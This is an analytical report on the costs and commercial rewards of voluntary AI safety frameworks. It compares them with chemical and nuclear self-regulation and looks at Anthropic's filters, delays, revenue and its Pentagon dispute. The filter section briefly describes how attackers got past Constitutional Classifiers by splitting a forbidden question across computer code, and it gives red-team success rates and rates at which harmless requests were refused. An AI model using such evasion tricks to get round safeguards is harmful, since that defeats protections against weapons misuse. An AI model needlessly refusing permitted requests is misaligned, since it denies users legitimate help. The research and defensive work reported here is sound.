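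A later study with more years of data, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (2013), found worse results for the programme. It followed 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. Dirtier firms were more likely to join, so simply comparing members with non-members could attribute to the code problems that members already had. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger accounted for this by predicting membership from other facts, such as whether a firm had belonged to the trade association before the code existed. They estimate that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to comparable plants, while pollution across the sample was falling by 4% a year. The estimate depends on those facts having no other connection with pollution, which is difficult to prove.

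The same two researchers found that Responsible Care did reduce accidents, though the size of the reduction is less certain. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), they estimate that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants each year, a fall of 69.3%. A second method, which matches members with similar non-members, gives a reduction of only 0.66 per 100. Even the smaller figure implies savings of $180 million a year. The larger one assumes that government pressure over pollution affected accidents only by making firms more likely to join, but a firm under scrutiny for its emissions might well have made its plants safer too.

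Companies may have responded differently to pollution and accidents because an explosion destroys their own equipment and injures their own staff, while much of the harm from routine emissions falls on other people. If AI developers behave the same way, their frameworks would probably do more to protect model weights, which companies already have good reason to guard, than to prevent misuse that harms other people.

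### What the code did for share prices

A code can also benefit an industry by protecting its reputation. Barnett and King (2008), in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, measured this using the share prices of 735 firms with chemical operations after 92 accidents between 1980 and 2000. For each firm, they calculated how far its share price moved over five days beyond what the wider stock market would predict. An average accident, which injured three or four employees, lowered the responsible company's share price by about 1.4%, and a death lowered it by a further 2.6%.

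Before Bhopal, an average accident reduced the share prices of other firms in the same line of business by about 0.3%. The loss rose to about 1.1% between Bhopal and the launch of Responsible Care, and was negligible after the launch. It shrank because accidents at member companies did less damage to other firms' share prices. When an accident happened elsewhere, members were no better protected than non-members.

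In the two-firm game, this resembles the shared benefit b rather than the sales gain g, which would give a firm an advantage over its rivals. Members paid for the programme, but non-members got the same protection. Large companies may still gain from joining. King and Lenox give the example of Du Pont, which had so much at stake in the industry's reputation that it could benefit even if others contributed nothing. A leading AI developer could reason in the same way.

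Barnett and King think communication was probably what reassured investors. Members gave thousands of plant tours, the association spent millions on advertising, and companies coordinated their responses when something went wrong. If so, the programme could have calmed the public even if its members had not become safer. The later accident findings suggest that investors may also have had better reasons for confidence. For AI, the worry is that a framework could make legislators and customers less anxious without reducing the danger.

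The share-price evidence has weaknesses. Only about 4% of the observations come from before Bhopal, and the researchers did not measure how much each company communicated. The recovery after 1989 could also reflect other changes that calmed investors. Barnett and King looked for evidence that memories of Bhopal had faded and found none. Fading memories also would not easily explain why accidents at member companies, in particular, became less harmful to other companies.

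### Adding outside auditors

Critics of Responsible Care often blamed its lack of outside inspection. Yosie, speaking for Responsible Care in the Duke Chronicle, said that by 2002 a modern management system had replaced the old codes and a new security programme required third-party verification. King, in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, cites a federal report that credited his work with Lenox for directly helping to improve the programme. He also lists features that effective codes tend to share, including impartial evaluation and pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation.

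The association's members had to obtain outside certification from 2005, which made it possible to test the critics' explanation. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, compared how accidents changed at member and non-member plants, using data on 1,136 facilities from 1996 to 2010. They found no statistically significant effect on the number or severity of accidents. This counts against the idea that any code will work once outsiders check it, though it doesn't prove that the audits were useless. Serious accidents are rare, so a modest improvement could be hard to detect, and members may already have made the easier improvements.

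ISO 14001, an international standard for managing a company's environmental impact, has a better record than Responsible Care. Both require procedures and do not set a level of pollution, but under ISO 14001 an outside auditor must certify that a facility follows them. Potoski and Prakash (2005), in *Covenants with Weak Swords*, studied more than 3,000 American facilities that the government regulated as major sources of air pollution. Certified facilities reduced their emissions more than uncertified ones, after allowing for past emissions, compliance records and the kinds of facility that chose to join, although the standard has limited monitoring and penalties (the "weak sword" of the title). All the facilities were subject to federal air pollution law, so the result does not show that audits would work without a regulator.

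Certification may also bring commercial rewards if it is aimed at buyers. Barnett and King point to research supporting this for ISO management standards, but they found that Responsible Care gave its members no special protection. An AI developer could in principle obtain a certificate that its corporate customers recognise. An auditor could confirm that the developer had run every test it promised and had switched on the required safeguards. A certificate for following procedures would not show whether the tests would catch a dangerous model or whether the threshold was in the right place, which are much harder to judge.

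### Nuclear operators and the regulator behind them

American nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. Barnett and King quote its founding chairman, who described each plant operator as "a hostage of each other licensee". INPO's plant inspection teams include staff from other utilities, who understand the equipment and have a stake in what they find.

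Joseph Rees, in the history of INPO that King and Lenox draw on, judged the organization highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. He attributed much of this success to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a federal agency that could punish utilities for ignoring their peers. INPO had twice given the commission its assessment of a plant, and the commission then carried out its own inspections and in one case ordered a shutdown. The utilities' mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, also requires them to belong to INPO, so a utility that left would risk losing its insurance.

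The evidence on the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is a case history. Every American nuclear operator joined, so members can't be compared statistically with non-members, as they can in the chemical industry. The government also tightened its own supervision after Three Mile Island, and the effects of that are difficult to separate from INPO's.

Frontier AI developers resemble nuclear utilities in some ways. They are few, each could suffer from another's disaster, and the worst accidents are too rare to study statistically. But regulation limited competition between the utilities, so they could share a lesson about a faulty valve without losing customers to each other. An AI developer that tells its competitors how it made a model safer may also help them release sooner. And a competitor whose framework is purely voluntary can ignore a warning from its peers without facing a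 regulator like the commission.

The insurance mandate that Trout proposes could supply some of the missing pressure. It would encourage a specialised insurer, ideally a mutual owned by its policyholders, to cover a few major AI developers. This insurer would be well placed to demand inspections because developers could not easily switch to another. But Trout also notes cases in which insurers underpriced risks to win market share or encouraged clients to treat safety as a box-checking exercise. Competition between insurers can therefore weaken standards, just as competition between the companies they insure can.

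Outsiders could measure the chemical industry's conduct, which they can't do for AI. Factories had to report their emissions by law, whether or not they had joined the code, and King and Lenox used those reports to discover that members were not improving faster than non-members. They warn that such a study would be almost impossible in many industries. A comparable study of AI developers would need figures on failed safeguards, attempted misuse and skipped tests from every company, including those without a framework.

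### How California's rules spread

Governments can also raise standards beyond their own borders. In *Trading Up* (1995), David Vogel calls this the "California effect", after the state's strict limits on car exhaust. California was too large a market for carmakers to abandon, so they designed cars that met its limits. Once a company has paid for a cleaner design, selling that car everywhere may be cheaper than also making a dirtier version. The company also has a reason to support the same rule elsewhere, because its rivals would then have to pay to meet it too. Trade can therefore spread strict standards, although many people fear that it rewards the places with the weakest rules.

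Vogel's evidence is historical, and the mechanism he describes depends on a government that can keep a product out of a valuable market. No AI developer has this power over its rivals. A developer that publishes a strict framework is more like a carmaker that voluntarily fits a better exhaust filter while its competitors can still sell dirtier cars to the same customers. A very large buyer could come closer to having California's power by refusing to buy any model without specified safeguards.

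The economic case for a single design also applies only partly to AI. A developer can run the same model with stricter filters for some customers, which is much cheaper than building a second kind of car, so strict rules in one market need not change what customers elsewhere receive. Safeguards trained into the model are more likely to spread, because a separate version would mean more training and testing. Security and the pace of development are company practices rather than product features, so trade could spread them in the same way only if a government made them a condition of access to its market.

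## What enforcing a framework costs the developer

In the two-firm game, c stood for everything a developer gives up by enforcing its framework. For a real company, that includes the cost of running filters, refusals of some harmless requests, delays, sales lost by limiting who can use a model, and spending on staff and security. Anthropic has measured the cost of its filters precisely, but evidence on the rest comes mostly from executives' statements, press reports and the documents for Anthropic's share offering.

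### Filters and refused requests

To meet its ASL-3 standard for biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic built filters called Constitutional Classifiers. The system described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) has two filters. One checks the user's request, and the other checks the answer as the model writes it and can cut it off partway. Each filter is a language model whose training examples come from a written list of permitted and forbidden subjects. The list permits explanations of school chemistry but not instructions for purifying restricted chemicals.

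Running the filters added 23.7% to the computing power needed to answer users, and the system refused an extra 0.38% of requests on Claude's website. With the filters, it blocked more than 95% of automated attempts to trick it into giving out chemical weapons information, compared with 14% without them. An earlier prototype withstood more than 3,000 hours of attacks by outside testers, but it refused far more requests.

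Attackers later found ways round the filters, for example by scattering the pieces of a forbidden question through computer code. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) first responded by judging each answer together with the request that prompted it. This worked better but made the filters about 50% more expensive to run. They then cut the cost with a linear probe, a simple formula that uses numbers the model already computes while writing its answer. In their example, based on Google's Gemma models, a probe needs about 377,000 calculations for each token (a word or part of a word), while a small separate filter needs about 8 billion. The probe checks all traffic and passes only the suspicious 5.5% to a separate filter.

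The final system used 3.5% as much computing power as the older design. If the older filters still added about 24% to the cost of running a model, the new ones would add less than 1%. This estimate is rough because the two papers tested filters on different models. The new filters were also harder to beat. Testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 against the older design.

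Refusals fell to 0.05% of requests in a month-long trial on real traffic. Comparing this with the original 0.38% exaggerates the benefit of the new design, because Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the older design refused only 0.073%. Much of the improvement may have come from better tuning.

These averages also don't show which customers get refused. Programmers would hardly notice a filter for nerve agents, but biologists might. If biologists sent 1% of all requests and received all the refusals, an average rate of 0.05% would mean that the filters refused 5% of the biologists' requests, which might be enough to make a drug company choose another developer. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate filters did.

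In its February 2026 post, Anthropic wrote that it had introduced the ASL-3 safeguards on its own and "at reasonable costs to the operation of the company". It gave no figure, and added that this might not hold at higher capability levels. Keeping records of what users type may also put off some customers. thezvi lists data-retention issues with Fable, one of Anthropic's models, among the reasons for the company's slower third quarter, but does not separate their effect from the effect of models users disliked.

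### Delays

Delays are expensive because AI models become outdated quickly. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the quarter before its share offering came from models less than six months old, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*. Customers can also leave easily. Two customers provided almost a quarter of Anthropic's 2025 revenue, and many of its largest customers have no long-term contract, according to Dagens PS's *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller*, a Swedish account of the draft prospectus.

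Anthropic's best-known delay came before it had a safety framework. It had a version of Claude in 2022 but held it back from general release, and OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November that year. Anthropic limited the first Claude to users it had approved. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* recounts that the general public had to wait for Claude 2 in July 2023, more than seven months after ChatGPT's launch.

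It is hard to say how much Anthropic lost by not releasing Claude earlier. Claude might not have caught on as ChatGPT did, and Anthropic was a small company that would have needed time to prepare for millions of users anyway. Any damage was not permanent. Anthropic later concentrated on business customers, and by June 2026 it had overtaken OpenAI as the most valuable AI start-up, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO*.

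Anthropic's six-week delay in late 2026 affected only the initial training of a future model. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical commentary, notes that the October prospectus had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" to better protect the model's weights from theft. Anthropic kept releasing finished models during the delay, including new versions of Fable and Mythos on 9 November. Any lost sales would therefore come later, when the delayed model would otherwise have been on the market.

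By a rough calculation, a six-week delay could cost Anthropic $2.6 billion in revenue in a quarter the size of the third quarter of 2026, when its revenue grew by 45% to $16.8 billion. This assumes that growth continues at that rate and that the delay pushes back all later sales by six weeks, which would make each quarter's revenue about 16% lower than it would otherwise have been. The real loss is probably smaller, since Anthropic may make up time in later stages of training and can keep winning customers with its existing models. But it could be larger if a rival used those six weeks to overtake it. Pausing also saves little money, because Anthropic must pay for most of the chips it has rented whether or not it uses them, though it can use them for other work.

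Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% on the morning the delay made headlines, but the rise is weak evidence of how investors viewed the delay. Tech Trenches points out that index funds had to buy the stock that day because MSCI was adding it to its indexes. Outsiders also cannot check the original start date, so they must rely on Anthropic's account of how long the delay was.

Anthropic has also promised to wait 14 days before using any new frontier model for research that would make later models more capable. Safety and security research is exempt. This probably burdens Anthropic much less than postponing a training run would, since researchers can keep using the previous model in the meantime.

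OpenAI also interrupted some of its training in 2026. More visibly to customers, it cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns, according to Wall Street Journal and Financial Times reports cited by Dagens PS. The cost of cancelling depends on how many customers would have paid for the new version rather than staying with GPT-6 Astra, and on how many went to a competitor.

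### Sales lost by limiting access

A developer can also finish a model and sell it only to selected users, or to nobody. Anthropic held Mythos back from general release between February and June 2026. Partners meanwhile used it to find and fix security weaknesses in software, so it may still have earned some revenue. Tech Trenches quotes Amodei's estimate that the company probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". He was defending Anthropic's record against a critic, so he had a reason to stress the sacrifice.

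If most revenue comes from models less than six months old, holding a model back for four months uses up two-thirds of the period when it would sell best. The developer may keep some of those sales if customers buy its older models while they wait. But the new model may face much stronger competition when it goes on sale. Hürriyet Daily News cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that open models, which anyone can download and modify, are on average only about four months behind closed ones. One open model, from the Chinese company Moonshot, costs half as much as Claude Opus 5.5.

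Better filters can reduce these losses. Tech Trenches reports that Anthropic is holding some newer models back from general release until its misuse classifiers improve. For such a model, the developer should compare the cost of the filter with the profit lost by not selling the model. Even the 2025 filters, which added almost a quarter to running costs, would be worth paying for if they let the developer sell a profitable model months earlier.

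A developer can also sell a model but withhold some of its functions, as Anthropic does when it filters biology questions. This probably costs less than withholding the whole model, because most customers can still use it for everything else. But the developer gives up some customers in the fields where the model's scientific abilities are most valuable.

### Staff and security

The cost of some security measures is hard to estimate. NBC DFW's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models* reported in 2025 that Anthropic had set up an in-house security team and an executive risk council. The company had also said it would sweep its offices for hidden listening devices. Anthropic would have needed some of this protection even without a framework, so only the additional part counts towards c.

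The prospectus does not disclose how much Anthropic spends on safety research. In a draft described in the Reuters article *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026), the company called its safety work "resource-intensive" and was unsure what return it would bring. Wang and Soni also report that about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research in a sample week in July went to safety work. Safety research took a smaller share of the company's total computing power, which includes the power used to serve customers. The 6% figure includes research that no framework requires, and one week may not be typical.

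In late 2026, Anthropic moved more than 100 of its roughly 5,300 employees, about 2%, to safety work. The work they would otherwise have done matters more than their salaries, because experienced AI researchers are scarce and hard to replace quickly. If most of them came from the teams that make models more capable, the transfer could slow the next model by more than 2%.

A developer may be unable to achieve the strictest security by itself. Anthropic's February post cites a report by the research organisation RAND on protecting model weights from the most capable state hackers. RAND judged its highest security standard "currently not possible" and thought reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies. A company that committed to this standard could spend heavily and still fail to meet it.

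### The warning in the prospectus

Anthropic told investors in its October 2026 prospectus that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains" compared with those of less constrained rivals, as quoted by Hürriyet Daily News. The company also warned that the rest of the industry might not adopt similar measures, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. These statements are an unusually direct acknowledgement that safety measures can put a developer at a competitive disadvantage.

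But the warning is partly legal boilerplate. Companies that offer shares to the public must disclose the risks, and investors may sue if a prospectus leaves out an important one. Lawyers therefore have good reason to include even unlikely risks. In CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, notes that long lists of risks are common. Anthropic's list also covers natural disasters that could interrupt its supply of chips from Taiwan.

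Anthropic's risk section is long even by these standards, at 93 pages compared with 38 for SpaceX, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) puts it at 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 for Meta. But Quantinuum, a quantum-computing company, used 50,400 words, so length alone does not show that a company expects its safety measures to be costly.

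Anthropic's use of "could" gives no estimate of how likely or how large the slowdown might be. In the draft that Wang and Soni read, Anthropic also wrote that it believed the market would reward reliable and secure AI. The two statements are compatible if safety measures slow research but attract customers. Anthropic's disclosure that it had already postponed a training run is stronger evidence of a slowdown, because it describes a decision the company had made, and a false statement about that would carry legal risk.

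### Which costs rivals could match

Filters are now cheap enough for most large developers to copy. Cunningham and colleagues have published the method, and any company can build a probe for its own model because it has access to the model's internal calculations. It would still have to pay for training data and testing, which took more than 1,700 hours for the final version of the published system. The main exception is a developer that lets people download its models. Users who run a model on their own computers can leave out the filter, so this developer would also have to change how it distributes its models.

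The largest companies should also be able to afford ordinary security and safety staff. Smaller developers would find this harder, because a security team costs much the same for a company with $1 billion in revenue as for one with $35 billion. None of them could protect themselves against the most capable states without government help.

Long delays and restricted releases are much harder to match, and how much they hurt a company depends on its position. Anthropic could hold Mythos back for four months partly because it was ahead of its rivals. If a developer that was already behind withheld a model, customers would buy a better one elsewhere. Google and Meta might find a delay easier to afford because they have advertising income, whereas Anthropic earns almost all its revenue from AI.

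Amodei does not seem to expect companies to accept long delays voluntarily. He wants Congress to make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one, roughly four to six times as long as the wait Anthropic has adopted on its own.

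## Whether customers reward safety commitments

A safety framework can win or keep a customer only if the customer knows about it, believes the developer will follow it, and cares enough about it to choose that developer over one with a better or cheaper model. No published study appears to have measured how often this happens. Surveys and spending data offer evidence on some of these conditions. So does Anthropic's 2026 dispute with the US Defense Department, although that dispute was about limits on how the military could use Claude, not the company's framework.

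### What buyers know and believe

Most Americans who use AI assistants have heard of Claude, but few rely on it. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026) reports a survey of 1,999 of these users, conducted in June 2026 through Prolific, an online research panel. Zou, who works for a company called Profound, weighted the answers to match the ages and education of AI users nationally.

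| Assistant | Had heard of it | Main assistant overall | Main assistant for coding | Ranked in top three for trust by people who knew it but did not use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 99% | 58% | 39% | 54% |
| Gemini | 96% | 25% | 15% | 60% |
| Claude | 79% | 7% | 33% | 41% |

These figures measure whether people know a product's name, which they can easily know without knowing what its maker has promised. Zou's results on privacy suggest how much that difference matters. Nearly all the respondents worried about privacy, but knowing a platform's policy on training with users' conversations was a better predictor of whether they protected themselves than how worried they were. Customers probably know even less about safety frameworks than about privacy policies, because the frameworks are long documents about events that few customers ever think about.

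People who know both Claude and its rivals tend to trust Claude more. Among the 592 respondents who ranked both Claude and ChatGPT for trust, 59% put Claude higher, as did 66% of those who ranked both Claude and Gemini. But much of this trust comes from Claude's own users. Of those users, 76% ranked it among their three most trusted assistants, compared with 41% of people who knew of it but didn't use it. This gap weakens the evidence that Anthropic's reputation for safety attracts customers. Anyone can learn about a published commitment without using the product, so if Anthropic's RSP were the main source of trust in Claude, non-users should trust it more than they do.

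Zou concludes that Claude earns trust through use. But people who already trusted Anthropic may have been more likely to try Claude, which would also explain the gap. In that case, a reputation for safety may have attracted a minority who care about it. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations because people answered it only once.

Business buyers have more reason to read a framework. Sacra, a research firm, reports that more than 11,900 customers each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 in the year to September 2026 and together provided 74% of its revenue. A company spending that much can afford to have a lawyer examine the developer's promises, but the lawyer can't see whether the developer skipped a test or quietly relaxed a safeguard.

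Outsiders can at least test how a finished model behaves. The New Republic (2026) describes a March 2026 report on ten chatbots by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. Claude was one of two that consistently refused to help plan violent attacks, and the only one that tried to dissuade the would-be attacker. A school or a bank could reasonably consider this when choosing a supplier. But that customer would be rewarding Claude's refusals, which Anthropic could have trained into the model without a framework. The test does not show whether Anthropic would hold back a dangerous model.

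Users also judge a developer's honesty by how it handles everyday problems with its products. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026) tracked how Reddit discussions changed after model releases. After Claude 4.1, discussion of a perceived decline in performance grew more than any other subject, and 80% of the comments on it were negative. Some users objected less to the fault than to Anthropic's failure to admit that it was continuing. The other main complaint was about new weekly usage limits. People who post on Reddit are not typical customers, but the complaints show that a developer can lose credibility over an ordinary bug, whatever its record on catastrophic risk.

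### Which kinds of safety people pay for

Customers who want a "safe" AI system may want it to make few mistakes, keep their information private, resist hackers, or never help anyone build a biological weapon. A safety framework mainly addresses the last of these, but the available evidence on what customers will pay for is mainly about the other three.

Zou's survey included a choice experiment, which estimates the value of a feature from how people trade it against price. Each respondent made six choices between two imaginary subscription plans, and could decline both. The plans differed in monthly price and in whether staff reviewed conversations, whether the company trained its model on them, and whether answers contained sponsored content. Respondents placed the highest value, $11.20 a month, on keeping human reviewers out of their conversations. They would pay more for protection when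 the task was sensitive.

People may spend more freely in a hypothetical choice than with their own money. Zou also left out the cases where respondents chose neither plan, so the estimates show how people choose between subscriptions, not whether they would buy one. None of the features concerned dangerous capabilities, so the experiment doesn't measure how much customers would pay for a safety framework.

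The result on human reviewers could even mean that some safeguards put customers off. A customer who would pay extra to keep staff from reading a conversation may dislike the record-keeping that the ASL-3 measures require, even if only software normally examines the records.

Amodei told Fortune that "businesses value trust and reliability", and that Anthropic had found "synergies" between its safety work and models that appeal to companies. This is plausible where the same work serves both safety and customers. Research that makes a model follow instructions more dependably could prevent a billing error as well as a dangerous action, and a good security team may protect customers' data as well as the model's weights. But a rival that produced an equally reliable model without a framework would appeal to companies just as much. A customer like Tsoy's travel agency would also have little reason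 to pay for filters that block information about nerve agents.

Some commentators think that Anthropic's commitments help it sell to cautious industries. inter.capital, an investment site, claims that Anthropic's legal structure, Long-Term Benefit Trust and safety research have made it the default choice in finance, law, defence and healthcare, where buyers screen suppliers' governance. If they do, a developer could lose a contract for lacking the right documents, however good its model was. But inter.capital names no buyer or tender, and it credits the company's structure and research, not the RSP. Including defence is also odd, since the Defense Department had ordered its staff in March 2026 to remove Anthropic's products.

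Customers could have more influence if they asked for safeguards directly. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of about five years of research, reports that development teams became more willing to invest in responsible AI once customers showed concrete interest. For example, work on making models explain their decisions gained support inside companies when customers visibly wanted it. The review also suggests that many teams had previously felt little demand from customers. A few large buyers might therefore change a developer's priorities by insisting on an enforced framework. However, the review covers responsible AI in general, relies largely on what practitioners told researchers, and does not show that buyers have done this for catastrophic risks.

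### What explains Anthropic's growth

Anthropic's revenue rose from $41 million in 2023, the year it published the RSP, to $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025. It then made $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026). Its quarterly revenue also overtook OpenAI's, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s revenue passed OpenAI’s for the first time last quarter*. These figures show that a developer known for safety can succeed commercially, but they don't show why customers chose it.

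Coding is a better explanation than the RSP for why people choose Claude. Claude was the main assistant for 7% of Zou's respondents overall but for 33% of those who used AI for coding, close to ChatGPT's 39%. The RSP applies whatever the user is doing, so if people chose Claude because of it, Claude should also do well in tasks where trust matters a great deal, such as personal advice and companionship. Yet Zou found that people used Claude significantly more for coding than for companionship. One would expect a large difference between tasks if Claude were simply better at some of them.

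Companies seem to favour Claude for coding too. The site inter.capital gives Claude between 42% and 54% of corporate coding work, compared with about 21% for OpenAI. It calls the survey behind these figures independent but does not name it. The survey may have been run by an investor in Anthropic, who would benefit from making the company look successful, so the exact shares deserve less confidence than Zou's.

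More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the quarter before its share offering came from models less than six months old. This figure shows which Claude models customers buy, but not whether the RSP, which had existed for three years, led them to choose Anthropic. A customer that chose Anthropic for its framework and always switched to the newest model would produce the same figure as one that compared every developer's models each month.

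Changes in the third quarter of 2026 are more informative because they involve competitors. Anthropic's quarterly growth slowed from 145% to 45%, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. thezvi blames the slowdown mainly on model quality, noting that users disliked three successive versions of Claude Opus and that OpenAI's Astra was impressive. Willison (2026) quotes a report that OpenAI's annualised revenue rose 35% after it launched GPT-5.6 in July. Customers appear to respond to a better model within weeks. thezvi expected Anthropic to recover in the fourth quarter because its next model, Opus 5.5, was the best available, a reason that also has nothing to do with its safety framework.

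Price matters as well, even between models from the same developer. Willison cites data from the payment-card company Ramp showing that Opus 4.8 took 28% of Ramp clients' spending on Anthropic's models in July, and he thinks the high cost of another model, Fable, made it less popular. *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (Axios, 2026) includes a consultant's account of a client that accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month. Axios also reports that 40% of the nearly 1,000 companies surveyed by the consultancy Bain said AI had cut their costs by less than 10%. Buyers disappointed with their savings have a strong reason to try something cheaper.

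Many customers have tried open models. On Vercel, a platform that offers software developers many companies' models, open models handled more than half of all text in August, up from 13% in April. Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of the spending. If it received 65% of the spending for just under half of the text, the most it could have handled, Vercel's customers paid almost twice as much per unit of text for Claude as for the average of everything else. If Claude handled less, the premium was even larger. Some buyers will pay more for Claude, but the figures do not show how much of the premium is for its capability and how much, if any, is for trust in its developer.

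*Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement* (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026) reports that many of these buyers have no long-term contracts and can cut their spending at any time. About 43% of Zou's respondents deliberately used different assistants for different tasks, and people whose main assistant was Claude were the most likely to do so. A developer could therefore gain or lose customers quickly over its safety framework if they cared about it, but customers can also leave a careful developer when its latest model disappoints them.

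Much of Anthropic's growth did not require customers to switch from another developer. Sacra puts its net revenue retention at about 900%, which on the usual definition means that customers from a year earlier were together spending nine times as much. Some may have moved work from another developer, but many were probably just using AI far more. In its prospectus, quoted by The New Republic, Anthropic also attributes new business to individual users, calling them a "powerful top-of-funnel engine" because people who like Claude at home recommend it at work. Anthropic says these people have experienced Claude's value firsthand, which is another reason to credit the product for the growth.

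### The dispute with the Defense Department

In July 2025, Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the US Defense Department. The department demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass domestic surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons.

According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026), President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on social media on 27 February 2026 that they intended to remove Anthropic from the federal supply chain. On 3 March, Hegseth formally found that the company presented a supply-chain risk. The department's chief information officer then ordered the removal of all Anthropic products from its systems within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in the department's work. According to Thubron's *Anthropic just lost another round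 in its fight with the Pentagon*, contractors had to certify compliance but could still use Claude for other work.

The government had relied on two laws, so Anthropic challenged it in two courts. In California, a federal court first blocked a broader ban on Claude. On 27 August, it set aside the designation under one of the laws. The court read that law as covering sabotage or subversion by an adversary, not a company's good-faith enforcement of its contract. Associated Press' *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) reports that the judge found the Pentagon had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising its views on the use of AI.

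The appeals court in Washington, however, which heard the challenge under the other law, refused to suspend the designation while the case continued and upheld it on 25 September by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority did not think this law required malicious intent. The government had shown that Claude refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible military operation would break its terms of use. The majority thought it reasonable to fear that Claude might fail during an operation. The dissenting judge thought the law did require malicious intent.

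Anthropic asked the court to reconsider, arguing that the decision would expose American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). On 18 November, the government urged the full court to reject the request, arguing that the case raised no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

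The dispute concerned usage limits, not the RSP. Anthropic could have accepted the department's terms and still run every test for biological weapons that its framework required. Any customers who supported its stand, including any who downloaded the Claude app or bought a subscription in sympathy, were therefore rewarding its position on surveillance and weapons. In any case, Claude was still the main assistant of only 7% of Zou's respondents in June, about four months after the dispute became public.

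The direct loss was small for a company of Anthropic's size. Even if the $200 million contract had all fallen within one year, it would have been about 0.6% of the $35 billion that Anthropic earned in the year to September 2026. The indirect loss could be larger, because a contractor may find it simpler to drop Claude than to keep it away from military projects. Anthropic's revenue nevertheless rose from $4.73 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to more than $11.5 billion in the second, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s quarterly revenue passed $11.5bn, up more than 14-fold* (2026). The dispute may have won Anthropic some customers and lost it others, but demand for AI was rising so quickly that total revenue might not show either effect.

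The Washington decision could still matter for frameworks. The majority held that Anthropic had "manipulated" Claude, in the law's sense, by training it not to perform certain tasks, and that the company's reasons were irrelevant. A safeguard that makes a model refuse questions about dangerous biology also restricts what it can do. A government customer might therefore regard such a safeguard as a defect, particularly if its own scientists needed the answers, so g could be negative for some customers. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that its views on AI safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*).

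### How to measure the effect of a framework

A good experiment would offer buyers the same model at the same price and vary only what they learned about its developer. One group would receive the usual information about performance, privacy and security. A second would also read an accurate summary of the developer's safety framework, and a third would read the same summary and learn whether an outside auditor had confirmed that the developer enforced the framework. Comparing the first two groups would show how much buyers value a published framework, and comparing the last two would show how much they value evidence that it is enforced. The participants should be people who choose software for companies, since large customers provide most of Anthropic's revenue.

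Buyers should also have to spend real money. *PRISM-X* (2026), a study of personalised AI models, shows how to arrange this. Its participants talked to four assistants and stated the most they would pay for a weekly subscription to each. The researchers then picked one assistant at random and sold access at cost to anyone who had bid at least that much. The best strategy was to bid honestly. If the cost was $4, for example, someone who valued the subscription at $5 would pay only $4 after bidding $5, but would miss a good deal by bidding $3 to save money.

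A choice experiment like Zou's would be cheaper and could include safeguards that no company yet offers, but the purchases would be imaginary. *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) applies this method to ethical principles for AI systems. A version for safety frameworks would vary the safeguards against catastrophic misuse separately from reliability and privacy. Otherwise, buyers might assume that a developer with a strict framework also makes fewer ordinary mistakes, and the researchers would not know whether buyers were paying for the framework or for fewer mistakes.

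The experiment would have to be fairly large to detect a modest effect. If 20% of buyers would choose a developer without knowing about its framework and 23% would choose it if they knew, the researchers would need about 2,900 buyers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. The total for two groups would be about half the number of Anthropic customers spending $100,000 or more. Detecting an increase from 20% to 30% would take only about 290 buyers per group. Asking each buyer to make several choices would reduce both numbers.

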